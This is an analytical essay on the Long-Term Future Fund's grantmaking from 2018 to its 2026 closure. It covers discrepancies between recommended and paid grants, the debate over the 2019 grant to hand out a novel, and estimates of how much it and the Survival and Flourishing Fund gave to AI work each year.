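At first, Nick Beckstead chose the grants. In July 2018, the forum post *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* complained about the lack of news from the two funds he managed. Its author had asked about the funds in April and learned that neither had made a grant since January.

The next payout came within a month of the complaint. Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, explains one set of decisions for both LTFF and the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund that supported building the effective altruism community. LTFF gave $488,994 to MIRI, $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), $162,537 to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, for a total of $917,002. This is in line with the $917,000 given for the Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018).

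Two details of this payout could mislead someone adding up grants. Beckstead counts five grantees across both funds, but only four organisations received LTFF money. CEA, the charity that hosted the fund, received 18% of that money.

By November 2018, Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Fallshaw, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka had taken over from Beckstead (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018). They wanted to finish before the end-of-year giving season and ran a very short application process. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018), they ran out of time to evaluate many promising applications and left part of the roughly $120,000 available unspent. The fund counts four grantees for that round, but there were probably five. MIRI ($40,000), a forecasting community run by Ozzie Gooen ($20,000), the AI research non-profit Ought ($10,000) and an AI safety conference ($4,500) account for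 only $74,500 of the $95,500 granted.

### From 23 recommendations to 21 grants

The same five managers had far more to spend in the next round. A donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000 after applications had closed, so they reopened the round for another two weeks. They received almost 100 applications and recommended 23 grants, worth $923,150.

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published the list on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, before CEA had finished its checks. The post opens with a warning that the grants are "only recommendations", but the sum at the bottom of the list is labelled "Total distributed". The warning was easy to miss, and *Latest EA Updates for April 2019* (2019), a newsletter, reported that the fund "has granted $923,150".

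Habryka guessed in the comments that one or two of the grants would prove unworkable, and two did. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), the later version on the fund's website, lists 21 grants totaling $875,150. The total is $48,000 lower than in the earlier version because CEA never paid two of the recommended grants.

One was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor who wanted to spend a year testing new projects, including ways to prevent burnout. CEA found that the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. She submitted a revised version in the next round, and the managers recommended it too, but CEA declined again because it considered the request outside the fund's historical scope. A private donor then paid for it.

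The other was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of a novel to participants in mathematics competitions. The website lists this grant as not approved, but CEA hadn't decided on it when a private donor offered the money.

Lee's case shows that the power of CEA, the host charity, went beyond legal checks. The second time, CEA disagreed with the managers about what the fund was for. Anyone using LTFF's forum posts as a record of spending therefore needs to check for later versions, even when a grant seems legally straightforward.

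The August 2019 round had a similar problem with larger sums. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) gives $415,697 as distributed. It separately lists $150,000 for CFAR and $10,000 for the researcher Jake Coble, which the managers recommended but LTFF did not pay. Adding the CFAR recommendation alone would raise the round's total by 36%. The forum copy of the report gives a total of $439,197, which is $23,500 more than the website's, possibly because some grants fell through after the managers posted that copy.

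The website's totals are therefore the better record of spending, but its payout dates are unreliable. The April 2019 report has a payout date of 21 March, although CEA was still checking the grants in April. This doesn't affect the yearly total, since both months are in 2019. A similar delay in the round with a payout date of 22 November 2019 could have moved some of its $466,000 into 2020.

### What the managers explained

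The April 2019 report explains every grant, but the explanations vary widely in length. Wage wrote two sentences about a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who was developing role-play exercises about AI strategy. Habryka wrote more than a thousand words about a $150,000 grant to CFAR. He wrote 15 of the 23 explanations, and many of them include parts of the application, his doubts and what would change his mind.

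The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the explanation, so it may not reflect the views of the other four. Each manager scored every application from −5 to +5 unless they had a conflict of interest. The managers then discussed any application that at least one of them liked.

Some managers felt that this favoured grants everyone thought vaguely good over grants that anyone was excited about. The managers then switched to a second method. Each proposed how to spend 15% of the budget, largely at their own discretion but subject to a veto, and made further suggestions for another 45%. The second method produced nearly the same list as the first, adding one grant and dropping another.

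Habryka wrote that he felt least confident about $10,000 for Orpheus Lummis to study AI safety, and that he had not had time to look into the reviews of Lummis's work. He also recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner's doctoral research, though he doubted that its main idea would solve the core problems of AI alignment. He did so because he admired how Turner worked and because researchers he trusted were more enthusiastic. He disclosed that he lived in the same house as Connor Flexman, who received $20,000 for independent research.

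The managers corrected the forum post as people replied. Habryka, for example, clarified who would receive the novels and added that he was technically a CFAR employee because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, the forum he ran. He also added a note beside his claim that one of CFAR's founders had stepped back, saying he had become less sure of it.

### The dispute over the novel

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Its characters use scientific reasoning to understand a magical world. Yagudin wanted to give four-volume hardback sets, costing up to $43 each, to about 650 participants in the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad.

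Habryka argued that many of the most capable people in his community had joined after reading the book, including some of the managers and grantees. He thought it taught people to form hypotheses and abandon them when predictions failed. He also thought mathematics competitors were a promising audience because they were talented and still young enough to change their plans. He didn't know Yagudin or have a strong recommendation for his team, and called this the weakest part of the case.

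The longest objection came from a commenter who thought the grant fell short of effective altruism's own standards of evidence. The commenter wrote that if the aim was to recruit people, there were cheaper books that were actually about effective altruism, and a link to a talk would be free. The commenter also argued that the grant made little sense as a way to teach reasoning, since Olympiad winners needed this less than almost anyone, and feared that newcomers who saw the grant would lose faith in the whole movement.

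Habryka replied that he didn't want to recruit anyone. He thought it would be wrong to push school students towards a community, and preferred to help them think better and consider the long-term future. The organisers had read the novel and were happy to hand it out, but he expected them to see the suggested alternatives as advocacy. Another commenter defended the book's educational value, arguing that people who are good at mathematics don't necessarily have good judgement about practical questions.

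The critic also thought Yagudin's group had promised the books before it had the money. Yagudin said this was a misunderstanding. He said he had asked the organisers whether they would accept the books if he found a sponsor, and that nobody was relying on him to deliver them.

Habryka and the critic disagreed about what evidence a grantmaker owes its donors. Habryka thought managers should fund whatever they expect to do the most good, even when they can't easily convey their reasons to an outsider, and then explain as much as they can. The critic had also complained that newcomers wouldn't know how risky the grants could be, since an introduction to effective altruism recommended the funds to people who wanted to give effectively. Habryka replied that LTFF's website listed reasons not to donate, the first of which conveyed that the fund looked for early-stage projects that might lack proven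 methods or a strong track record. He conceded that this was not necessarily the same as warning donors about risky grants.

Habryka's reply answers the suggestion to hand out other books, because the organisers had to agree to the prize, but it doesn't answer the question of cost. His evidence that the novel had drawn in capable people came from those who had joined, and he had no comparable information about readers who hadn't. Nobody in the exchange showed that the books would do more good than another $28,000 grant.

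Some people who liked the idea suggested sending only the opening chapters, or dividing the story into smaller volumes, because 2,000 pages might put students off. Habryka preferred the full set because he thought it was a more impressive prize and readers could lend it to friends. Yagudin said he had too little time to experiment at the 2019 competition but would consider the suggestions for 2020.

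### Other complaints

A larger grant, $150,000 for CFAR, passed CEA's checks and made up 17% of the final total. CFAR ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and Habryka himself doubted that it could maintain its earlier quality after its founders and many early staff had left. Commenters asked why the managers would give it so much money without conditions.

He answered that CFAR had skipped its autumn fundraiser while it investigated its mistakes in handling a community dispute, and might have to lay off staff if it didn't get a grant. He thought CFAR's past work had been valuable enough to justify keeping it going until he could examine it properly. He opposed attaching conditions to the grant because outsiders often misjudge what an organisation can easily change, and because a recipient might do only the minimum to meet them.

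The objection to Lee's grant was that someone with two years in the field should have more concrete results. One commenter worried that organisations had historically set a lower bar for members of the San Francisco Bay Area community. Habryka had seen the grant partly as a way for someone leaving a poorly paid job to recover and find new work. He had written that he would be unlikely to support a renewal without an exciting new project.

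Several people complained more broadly that applicants needed connections. Habryka had said he turned down some good plans because he couldn't assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have. He denied that applicants had to know a manager personally, and said he had never dealt directly with about six of the grantees he wrote about. But recommendations from people he trusted counted for a lot.

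He estimated that checking an unfamiliar applicant properly would take five to ten additional hours. The managers were unpaid and mostly had other full-time jobs. One commenter suggested spending about 5% of the fund on staff to help them, and Habryka was already considering part-time help.

Other readers defended the list. One calculated that 20 of the 23 recommendations, with 73% of the money, went to small projects that individual donors and large foundations would probably have missed. This reader assumed that was true of every recipient except MIRI, CFAR and Ought, so the figures show that LTFF mostly funded small recipients, but not that those recipients had no other source of money. Private donors funded both grants that CEA did not approve.

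### How much of the April 2019 money went to AI

AI received 44% of the $875,150 if one counts only grants whose main subject is clearly AI, including research, training and public communication.

| Main subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12 | $381,900 | 44% |
| Other catastrophic risks | 1 | $26,250 | 3% |
| Community, rationality and forecasting | 8 | $467,000 | 53% |

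The AI group includes MIRI and Ought ($50,000 each), Robert Miles's educational videos ($39,000) and AI Safety Camp ($25,000). The only grant for another catastrophic risk funded a biosecurity meeting. The rest went to CFAR, forecasting projects, a community centre in Moscow, research on the psychology of effective altruism, and two people with broad remits.

LTFF's grants are easier to classify than SFF's because LTFF explains them. For example, Nikhil Kunapuli received $30,000 to study "biological complex systems", and only the write-up makes clear that he was using biology to clarify ideas in AI safety. Two other $30,000 grants, to Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, also have titles that could make their subject unclear. Misclassifying all three would lower the AI share by ten percentage points.

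Four grants in the third group could plausibly count as AI:

- **CFAR, $150,000.** It ran workshops for programmers with MIRI and brought people into work on existential risk, but Habryka mainly valued its effect on how people reason.
- **Metaculus, $70,000.** Its team was helping to set up a private version of the site focused on AI.
- **Eli Tyre, $30,000.** He helped AI alignment researchers resolve disagreements, among a variety of other projects.
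- **Jacob L., $27,000.** He was building a forecasting platform for AI safety and policy researchers.

Counting all four raises the AI share to 75%. The last seems the clearest case, since its intended users were AI researchers, and counting it alone gives 47%. That is probably the best single estimate, though how CFAR is classified could move the share by 17 points.

Using the original 23 recommendations instead would lower the 47% to 44%, because neither of the unpaid grants was for AI. CEA's checks therefore changed the total and, slightly, the mix of causes.

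Only 3% went to other catastrophic risks, partly because of the managers' priorities. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters applied for money to study how people could get food and energy if the electricity supply failed. Habryka told its representative that he considered recovery from the collapse of civilisation less important than the areas he usually supported. He also thought the group had not yet resolved basic questions about how likely such a collapse was.

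### Shorter reports and unnamed grantees

After April 2019, LTFF planned to consider applications continuously and answer them every three or four months. Deadlines on 28 June 2019, 11 October 2019 and 31 January 2020 fit that plan and led to the next three reports in the table.

The explanations became shorter in November 2019, when the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) published brief reasons for grants to 15 recipients. In his *Long-Term Future Fund* post that month, Habryka wrote that internal restructuring, discussions about the fund's scope and fundraising had left too little time for longer explanations. He planned to publish more detailed reasons within a few weeks.

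Commenters in April had predicted that harsh reactions would discourage such detailed reports. The managers did write less afterwards, but they gave workload as the reason, and Habryka had said he was quite happy with how people received the April report. He may have said this out of politeness, and answering well over a hundred comments may also have made long explanations harder to sustain.

Reports also took longer to publish. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) has a payout date of 15 April but appeared on the EA Forum only on 18 September. By November 2020, Habryka reported three times as many applications as in the previous round and twice as many good ones, so the managers had more to evaluate and explain.

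None of the 23 recommendations in April 2019 was anonymous, but Habryka refused to identify unsuccessful applicants without their permission. He suggested that a future application form could ask for it. He also offered public feedback to applicants who requested it in the comments.

Two commenters in the same discussion gave reasons for letting successful applicants stay private. One thought the fund should have made the grant for the novels privately or not at all, because publishing it was bad publicity. The other worried that applicants would be less willing to have their grants discussed if strangers might ridicule them. LTFF had begun to let grantees stay private by the time of its report on the eleven months to March 2024.

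## Long-Term Future Fund reports since 2023

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out $5.36 million in the eleven months from May 2023 to March 2024, and about 87% of the money it publicly listed for that period went to AI work. LTFF appears to have published no payout report after the one covering those months. For the rest of 2024, and for 2025 and 2026, the only public sources are the EA Funds grants database and a lifetime total that EA Funds reported when LTFF closed in August 2026.

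### The last two payout reports

Two payout reports cover 2022, 2023 and the first months of 2024. The first is by Bergal and colleagues, and the second is by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 16 months | 11 months |
| Recommended total | $13.0M | $6,290,550 |
| Paid total | $12.16M | $5,363,105 |
| Gap | $0.84M (6%) | $927,445 (15%) |
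| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Acceptance rate, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

A desk rejection is one that the managers make without a full evaluation. Including those, the acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3%.

LTFF's monthly spending fell by more than a third between the two periods. Zhang and colleagues say the managers first raised their bar for grants at the end of 2022, when less money was available for work on the long-term future. They raised it several more times because LTFF itself was short of cash, and the bar peaked around September 2023. Donations and two-for-one matching from Open Philanthropy then let them lower it to roughly its early 2023 level.

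### Why 15% of the money was not paid

LTFF paid 18 fewer grants than its managers had accepted. If the 18 unpaid grants account for the whole dollar gap, they averaged about $51,500, compared with $38,000 for the grants LTFF paid. That is possible, but some of the gap may also come from grants that LTFF paid only in part.

Zhang and colleagues' write-ups of individual grants suggest how the gap might arise. Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 for a master's degree at Stanford, graduated a term early and won't need all of it. An anonymous biosecurity researcher applied for a year's stipend and found most of the money elsewhere while the managers were still deciding, so LTFF paid the remaining $17,000. The managers probably recommended only that smaller amount, so this grant wouldn't have added to the gap, but it would have if the researcher had found the other money a few weeks later.

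Delay is another possible explanation. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader quoted LTFF as saying it had put about the bottom 40% of grants above its bar on hold because it was unsure of its future funding. The reader knew of an applicant who hadn't been told this. Another applicant had emailed twice in four months without a reply, and someone from the fund apologised for the delay. It's unclear whether LTFF counted the grants on hold as recommended. If it did, some may still have been unpaid when the managers compiled their totals.

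The gap equals about seven weeks of recommendations at the period's average rate, so slow payment alone could explain it. Failed legal checks could also have contributed, as they did in 2019, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention any.

A sister fund had a similar gap. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (Linch, 2024) reports that the fund recommended $1,697,882 between June 2023 and March 2024 and paid $1,386,854, or 18% less. It accepted 49 applications and paid 41. ("Linch" is Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the LTFF report.) The gaps could be due to the checks or payment speed of the host the two funds shared, or to a shortage of cash, since both funds were unusually short of money in autumn 2023.

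The gap was much smaller, at 6%, in the sixteen months before May 2023. Applying either percentage to other years would therefore be risky.

### Anonymous grants and missing grants

Anonymous grants appear in LTFF's list with an amount and usually a purpose, so outsiders can still classify them. LTFF left other grants out of the list at the grantees' request, and outsiders know only their number and combined value.

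The list for May 2023 to March 2024 consists of a table of 122 grants and seven grants that Zhang describes at length. One of the seven, a $40,000 stipend for Logan Smith, is also in the table, so the list has 128 different grants. Adding the 13 that LTFF left out gives 141, the number it says it paid, so the paid total almost certainly includes those 13.

The dollar amounts don't match as well.

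| Grants, May 2023 to March 2024 | Number | LTFF's stated amount | Sum of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 103 | $4,043,035 (by subtraction) | $3,940,879 |
| Anonymous | 25 | $790,251 | $1,008,613 |
| Left out | 13 | $529,819 | not listed |
| **All grants** | **141** | **$5,363,105** | **$5,479,311, with those left out** |

The anonymous grants add up to $218,362 more in the list than in the summary. The largest is $275,000 for an AI interpretability platform, so LTFF may have listed the full award after paying only a first instalment. That can't explain why the named grants add up to about $102,000 less in the list than in the summary. Perhaps the managers took the summary figures and the list from their records at different times. The two differences partly cancel, so the overall difference is only 2%.

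LTFF left some grants out of its report at the grantees' request. These grants made up 10% of the total it paid in this period and 12% in the previous one, when 52 grantees with grants totaling $1.41 million asked to be left out.

Zhang had become slightly less favourable to anonymous grants over the year. They were meant for people with sensitive personal reasons for anonymity or, more rarely, for work on dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity because having a public funder can be annoying, and thought this made it harder for everyone else to judge what the fund was doing. At least one other manager disagreed. Zhang also put the share of anonymous grants at about 10%, but by the report's own count it was 18%, or 27% including grants left out of the report.

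### How much went to AI

The 128 listed grants are fairly easy to classify because nearly all of them have a stated purpose. A grant counts as AI here if that purpose is clearly research on AI systems, AI policy, or training, tools or public communication for people in those fields, whether or not the work is likely to prevent a catastrophe.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share of listed money |
|---|---|---|---|
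| Clearly AI | 101 | $4,296,535 | 87% |
| Possibly AI | 12 | $259,995 | 5% |
| Biosecurity | 8 | $165,962 | 3% |
| Rationality meetups | 2 | $145,000 | 3% |
| Other | 5 | $82,000 | 2% |
| **Total** | **128** | **$4,949,492** | **100%** |

AI's share is therefore 87%, or 92% with the doubtful cases. Applying these percentages to the $5.36 million that LTFF paid gives $4.7 million and $4.9 million. A similar rule gave 47% for LTFF's April 2019 grants.

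The doubtful cases are:

- $80,000 for Logan Strohl to develop a method of investigation for "the art of rationality", which LTFF says could help with problems like AI alignment
- $40,000 for Michael Parker, whose stated purpose is only "Project support"
- $40,000 for Effective Altruism Israel to support MentaLeap, a group of neuroscientists, AI researchers and cybersecurity experts
- $29,760 for Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, in two equal grants, to study Goodhart effects, which arise when people optimise a measure so hard that it stops tracking what they care about
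- $27,450 for an anonymous grantee to research new areas such as digital sentience
- $15,000 for Kurt Brown to build a tool that lets anonymous whistleblowers prove their credentials
- $27,785 for five others: two grants for research or productivity expenses, a mathematics degree, a stipend at a Washington think tank and a visit to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology

Kwa and Thomas were probably working on AI alignment, where Goodhart effects are a common concern. Counting their grants as AI still leaves the share at 87%. None of the others would change it by more than two percentage points.

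The grants that LTFF left out, which total $529,819, matter more. The strict share would fall to 78% if none of that money went to AI, and the broad share would be 93% if all of it did. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because one likely reason for leaving grants out applies to AI policy. When a commenter asked why nearly all the listed grants were technical, someone from the fund replied that few people applied for policy work, that many did better to join an existing organisation, and that the fund's association with effective altruism made it hard to publicise the policy grants it did make.

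The list fits the commenter's impression. Eleven grants, totaling about $205,000 or 4% of the listed money, are mainly for AI governance, policy or strategy. Adding $98,000 for Palisade Research, which planned demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities for policymakers, raises the share to 6%. Anyone using LTFF's public list to estimate how the fund split its money between technical and policy work would probably overestimate the technical share.

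Most of the AI money paid for individual researchers' living costs, often for three to twelve months. Many were working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network produces its answers. The largest named grants were $272,800 for Apart Research, which runs short research events and fellowships, and $200,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research.

Some people would dispute that all of this counts as AI safety. LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their work on steering language models into academic papers. The managers liked the research but recognised that better steering could also make AI systems more commercially useful and speed up their development. Zhang guessed that funding it was the right decision. Excluding grants with this problem would require judging each project, and the one-line purposes in the table don't give enough detail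 to do that.

### Splitting eleven months between two years

The $5.36 million covers eight months of 2023 and three of 2024, so it isn't a total for either year. The simplest way to split it between the years is in proportion to the number of months in each. Another is to group the grants by the "Award Date" month listed in the table.

| Method | 2023 part | 2024 part |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amount each month | $3.90M | $1.46M |
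| In proportion to award dates | $2.78M | $2.58M |

The second method assumes that the 13 missing grants and the six found only among the write-ups had the same mix of dates as the rest. It moves $1.1 million from 2023 to 2024 because LTFF's grants were far from evenly spread over time.

| Award date | Grants in the table | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May and June 2023 | 23 | $459,286 |
| July to September 2023 | 25 | $955,078 |
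| October to December 2023 | 33 | $988,844 |
| January to March 2024 | 30 | $1,724,342 |
| April 2024 | 11 | $501,857 |
| **Total** | **122** | **$4,629,407** |

Grants awarded in September 2023, when the funding bar was around its highest, total only $164,890. Grants awarded in March 2024 total $1,118,897, nearly seven times as much. Dividing the overall total evenly by month hides this recovery, so the award dates are the better guide to yearly spending.

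The table also includes 11 grants, worth half a million dollars in total, dated April 2024, although the period ended on 31 March. They must be among the 141 grants LTFF says it paid, since the count reaches 141 only if they are included. The managers probably approved them by the end of March, and the awards followed in April. Someone who started counting the next period from 1 April could count that money twice.

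The previous report covers sixteen months, including January to April 2023. Assuming equal spending each month, those four months account for a quarter of its $12.16 million, or $3.04 million. Adding this to the two figures above gives $6.9 million or $5.8 million for all of 2023. Both totals may be too high, because the managers had already raised their bar for funding by January 2023 and probably paid out less per month than in 2022. For the same reason, this method's estimate of about $9.1 million for 2022 may be too low.

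For 2024 the award dates give $2.58 million, including the April grants. No payout report covers the other months.

### The grants database

EA Funds launched a public database of its grants in 2022, partly to replace long reports like the one from April 2019. The managers found detailed reports valuable but time-consuming, and had published them more slowly than they wanted. *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (2022) favored having managers spend their limited time evaluating applications, and suggested they might highlight a few grants each month instead. It warned that EA Funds was still testing the database and some entries might be wrong.

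In April 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* contained 1,591 grants made between 2017 and 2025. Each entry gives the fund, the grantee, the amount and a short description of the project. The grants came from all four EA Funds programmes, including those for animal welfare and global health, so anyone who downloads the data needs to filter it to isolate LTFF's grants.

The database can be sorted by "Funding date", which EA Funds doesn't define there but which is probably closer to the date of payment than to the managers' approval. EA Funds said in the original announcement that the amounts were payouts and that it would generally add entries soon after paying. The April 2024 grants in the payout report also suggest a date after the decision. However, EA Funds describes the entries on the database page as grants it has "recommended", which suggests the date of the decision. It would therefore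 be unwise to rely on the funding date for grants made around the end of a year.

The database and the payout report should contain the same grants for the eleven months to March 2024. LTFF printed the full table of grants in the EA Forum version of the report. In the version on LTFF's website, Zhang and colleagues replaced the table with a link to the public grants for the period. If the database matches the table, a download should show 128 LTFF grants worth about $4.95 million, including the 11 dated April 2024. The forum table is the better record of what LTFF listed in 2024, since EA Funds can correct or add to the database later.

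Late additions have misled people before. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* found that grants had risen each year until a drop in 2023, but its author then explained in a comment that the 2023 data had been incomplete. LTFF did spend less in 2023 than in 2022, so the drop was partly real, but the missing entries would have exaggerated it. Data for the latest years may also be incomplete. In April 2026 the database had no grants from 2026 for any of the four funds. EA Funds was probably behind in adding them, since it's unlikely that none of the funds had made a grant in more than three months.

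Two other websites reuse LTFF's grant data. Manifund's *Trace* combines data from many funders and last updated its EA Funds records on 25 August 2026, so it could include newer entries than the April copy of the database. An AI system assigned most of its labels for each grant's cause, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate.

The other is the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which LTFF's managers launched in December 2023. An early version of ARM Fund's *Grants* page listed AI grants that the same managers had recommended through LTFF. ARM Fund had made no grants of its own at that point, so adding the listed grants to LTFF's spending would count them twice.

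### No payout reports for 2025 or 2026

LTFF continued to make grants after March 2024, but it seems never to have published another payout report. There are therefore no published figures for the rest of 2024, 2025 or 2026 on how much the managers recommended, how much LTFF paid or how many grantees asked to be left off the public list.

The managers don't appear to have explained the absence. The reason EA Funds gave in 2022, that reports took time away from evaluating applications, may still have applied. Most of the managers had other jobs, and EA Funds was also changing hosts in 2024 and 2025. But the change of hosts can't be the whole explanation, since EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund, which had full-time managers, published quarterly reports in 2025, both before and during the change.

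EA Funds gives LTFF's lifetime total as just under $35 million. Subtracting the $3.8 million reported for August 2018 to the end of 2020 and the $17.5 million in the two latest reports leaves roughly $13.7 million for the periods without reports: 2017 and early 2018, all of 2021, and the roughly 28 months between April 2024 and the closure. If EA Funds counted only public grants, the remainder is nearer $15.6 million.

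Even if all of that had gone out after March 2024, LTFF would have spent $490,000 to $560,000 a month, about the same as in the previous eleven months or slightly more. Since LTFF also made grants in 2021, the true rate must have been lower. This estimate is too rough to give a figure for 2025, but it makes a large, unnoticed increase in LTFF's spending unlikely.

### The closure and the new fund

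EA Funds announced on 11 August 2026 that LTFF was closing, and launched the Transformative AI Fund the same day. LTFF no longer takes applications or donations, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

LTFF's departing lead gave several reasons for stopping, besides the legal difficulties with some grants. Other funders now make many small AI safety grants, which was rare when LTFF began in 2017. He also thought full-time grantmakers struggle to develop deep views of their own because they spend too little time building organisations or doing technical research. LTFF had tried to solve this by using part-time managers who worked in the field, but they now had other work they considered more valuable. The new fund is hiring a full-time team instead.

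LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The Long-Term Future Fund planned to divide it as follows:

| Use of the remaining balance | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing LTFF applicants and other long-term projects, chosen by LTFF's managers | about $2.8M |
| Seed grant to the Transformative AI Fund | about $0.9M |

Most of the $2.8 million will go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which uses the S-Process and expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several funders. The managers' announcement doesn't mention a final payout report, so that round's results may be the best place to find LTFF's last grants. The Transformative AI Fund will regrant the seed grant, so a yearly total should include either the seed grant or the grants the fund makes with it, but not both.

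The new fund has a narrower scope than LTFF and will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. Most of the biosecurity grants in LTFF's last report would probably not qualify. Nearly all of the new fund's money should therefore count as AI spending under the rule used above. EA Funds also expects a small minority of the new fund's grants to go to subjects such as digital sentience, which a count limited to catastrophic risk would leave out.

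EA Funds plans to keep using the same database and to publish quarterly reports that break down grants by cause and size. The first is due before the end of 2026. Grants left out of the database for privacy will still count in the reports' totals. If EA Funds keeps to this plan, yearly figures for the new fund will be much easier to calculate than LTFF's, because the reporting periods will line up with calendar years.

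For now, outsiders have little evidence about the new fund. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, says in *Transformative AI Fund* that it evaluated LTFF in 2023 but doesn't think its favourable conclusion applies to a fund with a different team. It expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once there are grants to review.

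## Adding the two funds into yearly AI totals

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) together directed about $39 million to AI work in 2023. The total could range from $29 million to $42 million, depending mostly on which organisations count as working on AI. The table below gives a range for each year from 2019 to 2025. An asterisk marks a figure that rests on an assumption.

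| Year | SFF announced | SFF counted | LTFF paid | SFF AI share | LTFF AI share | AI total, low | AI total, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.01M | $2.89M | $1.76M | 40–85%* | 44–75%* | $1.9M | $3.8M |
| 2020 | $5.45M | $5.45M | $1.4M | 40–85%* | 44–93%* | $2.8M | $5.9M |
| 2021 | $19.37M | $18.69M | $3M–8M* | 40–85%* | 44–93%* | $8.8M | $23.3M |
| 2022 | $18.06M | $18.06M | $9.1M* | 40–85%* | 44–93%* | $11.2M | $23.8M |
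| 2023 | $42.29M | $41.53M | $5.8M–6.9M* | 59–85%* | 78–93%* | $29.0M | $41.8M |
| 2024 | $23.96M | $40.57M | $4.3M–6.5M* | 65–94% | 78–93%* | $29.7M | $44.2M |
| 2025 | $34.92M | $26.9M–34.6M* | $2.3M–5.2M* | 63–90% | 78–93%* | $18.7M | $36.0M |

The first column of amounts comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements. The second column differs in five of the seven years. For 2019 it adds the third-quarter grants that SFF never announced, and for 2024 it adds the Initiative Committee's grants. For 2021 and 2023 it leaves out SFF's grants to LTFF, which would otherwise be counted twice. For 2025 it gives the range of totals SFF could end up paying once recipients have claimed their Matching Pledges.

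The two funds' columns don't measure quite the same thing, since SFF's amounts are mostly recommendations and LTFF's are payments or estimates of payments.

The totals rose from 2020 to 2021 and from 2022 to 2023 wherever the true figures fall within these ranges, because the highest figure for each earlier year is below the lowest for the later one. The apparent fall from 2024 to 2025 is much less certain, because the 2024 figure includes grants from the Initiative Committee, whose 2025 grants may be missing from SFF's list. SFF's announced rounds grew by 46% between those two years.

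### Estimating LTFF's unreported years

LTFF's payout reports list up to $0.99 million for 2020, but the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives $1.4 million for the whole year. The $0.4 million missing from the payout reports probably includes grants from the application round that closed in June 2020.

The same report lists 27 grants since November 2020, worth $1,650,795. LTFF expected to recover up to $220,000 of that, so its net spending may have been slightly lower. The managers also expected to spend $3 million to $8 million in 2021. The table uses that range, but it is a forecast made in spring and a poor substitute for a total.

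The 2021 forecast helps estimate spending in the years after LTFF stopped publishing payout reports. Subtracting the reported payouts from EA Funds' lifetime total leaves $13.7 million to $15.6 million for the periods without reports. Subtracting the extra $0.4 million for 2020 and the forecast for 2021 leaves $5.3 million to $12.2 million for the 28 months from April 2024 to the closure. If LTFF spent this evenly, it paid out $190,000 to $440,000 a month, or $2.3 million to $5.2 million in 2025.

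This estimate ignores any grants from 2017 and early 2018, and counting them would lower it a little. It also means that LTFF's highest figures for 2021 and 2025 can't both be right, because more spending in 2021 leaves less for later years.

### Choosing AI shares for earlier years

SFF's AI share for 2019 to 2022 is the weakest part of the table. SFF seems to have spread its money more widely then, so the 2025 share would probably be too high for those years. The table uses 40% as a cautious minimum and 85%, the highest share found for the second half of 2023, as the maximum. Classifying the early rounds row by row could replace both figures with a measured share.

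For LTFF, the table applies the AI share found in April 2019, 44% to 75%, to that whole year. For 2020 to 2022, it keeps the 44% minimum but raises the maximum to the later 93%, because the fund had moved strongly towards AI by 2023. The AI share probably didn't stay at 44% until the end of 2022, so the true total for that year is probably well above the minimum.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the second half of 2023 makes it possible to calculate a share for that round. The same strict and broad rules as for 2024 and 2025 give these results, with LTFF left out and every early grant counted at the amount the recipient was meant to receive:

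| Recipients, 2023-H2 | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly AI | 61 | $12.16M | 59% |
| Unclear or mixed | 38 | $5.36M | 26% |
| Clearly something else | 18 | $3.01M | 15% |
| **Total without LTFF** | **117** | **$20.53M** | **100%** |

The last group includes SecureDNA ($835,930), SecureBio ($548,000), three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism ($405,000 in total) and Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford ($275,000).

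The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on both AI and biosecurity, makes up 29% of the middle group. Counting its $1,572,500 as AI spending raises the round's AI share by almost eight percentage points. Many Lightspeed recipients are also in this group because SFF gives only a label for each, such as "Hebbar Cognition Theory" or "Haddad Automating Experts". Some of them are probably AI projects, but the labels are too brief to confirm it.

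García's judgments for 2025 imply that about five sixths of the corresponding group was AI work. Applying the same fraction to 2023 gives an AI share of 81%, which may be slightly high if mixed organisations did less AI work in 2023 than in 2025.

### Working out 2023

SFF's announced total for 2023 is $42.29 million, including $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants. An estimate of AI funding should include Lightspeed's part, because the money was meant for real projects, regardless of who recommended them.

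The $2.51 million in early grants above the recommended amounts should also stay in the total. SFF says this money had already been paid out, so it is one of the more reliable parts.
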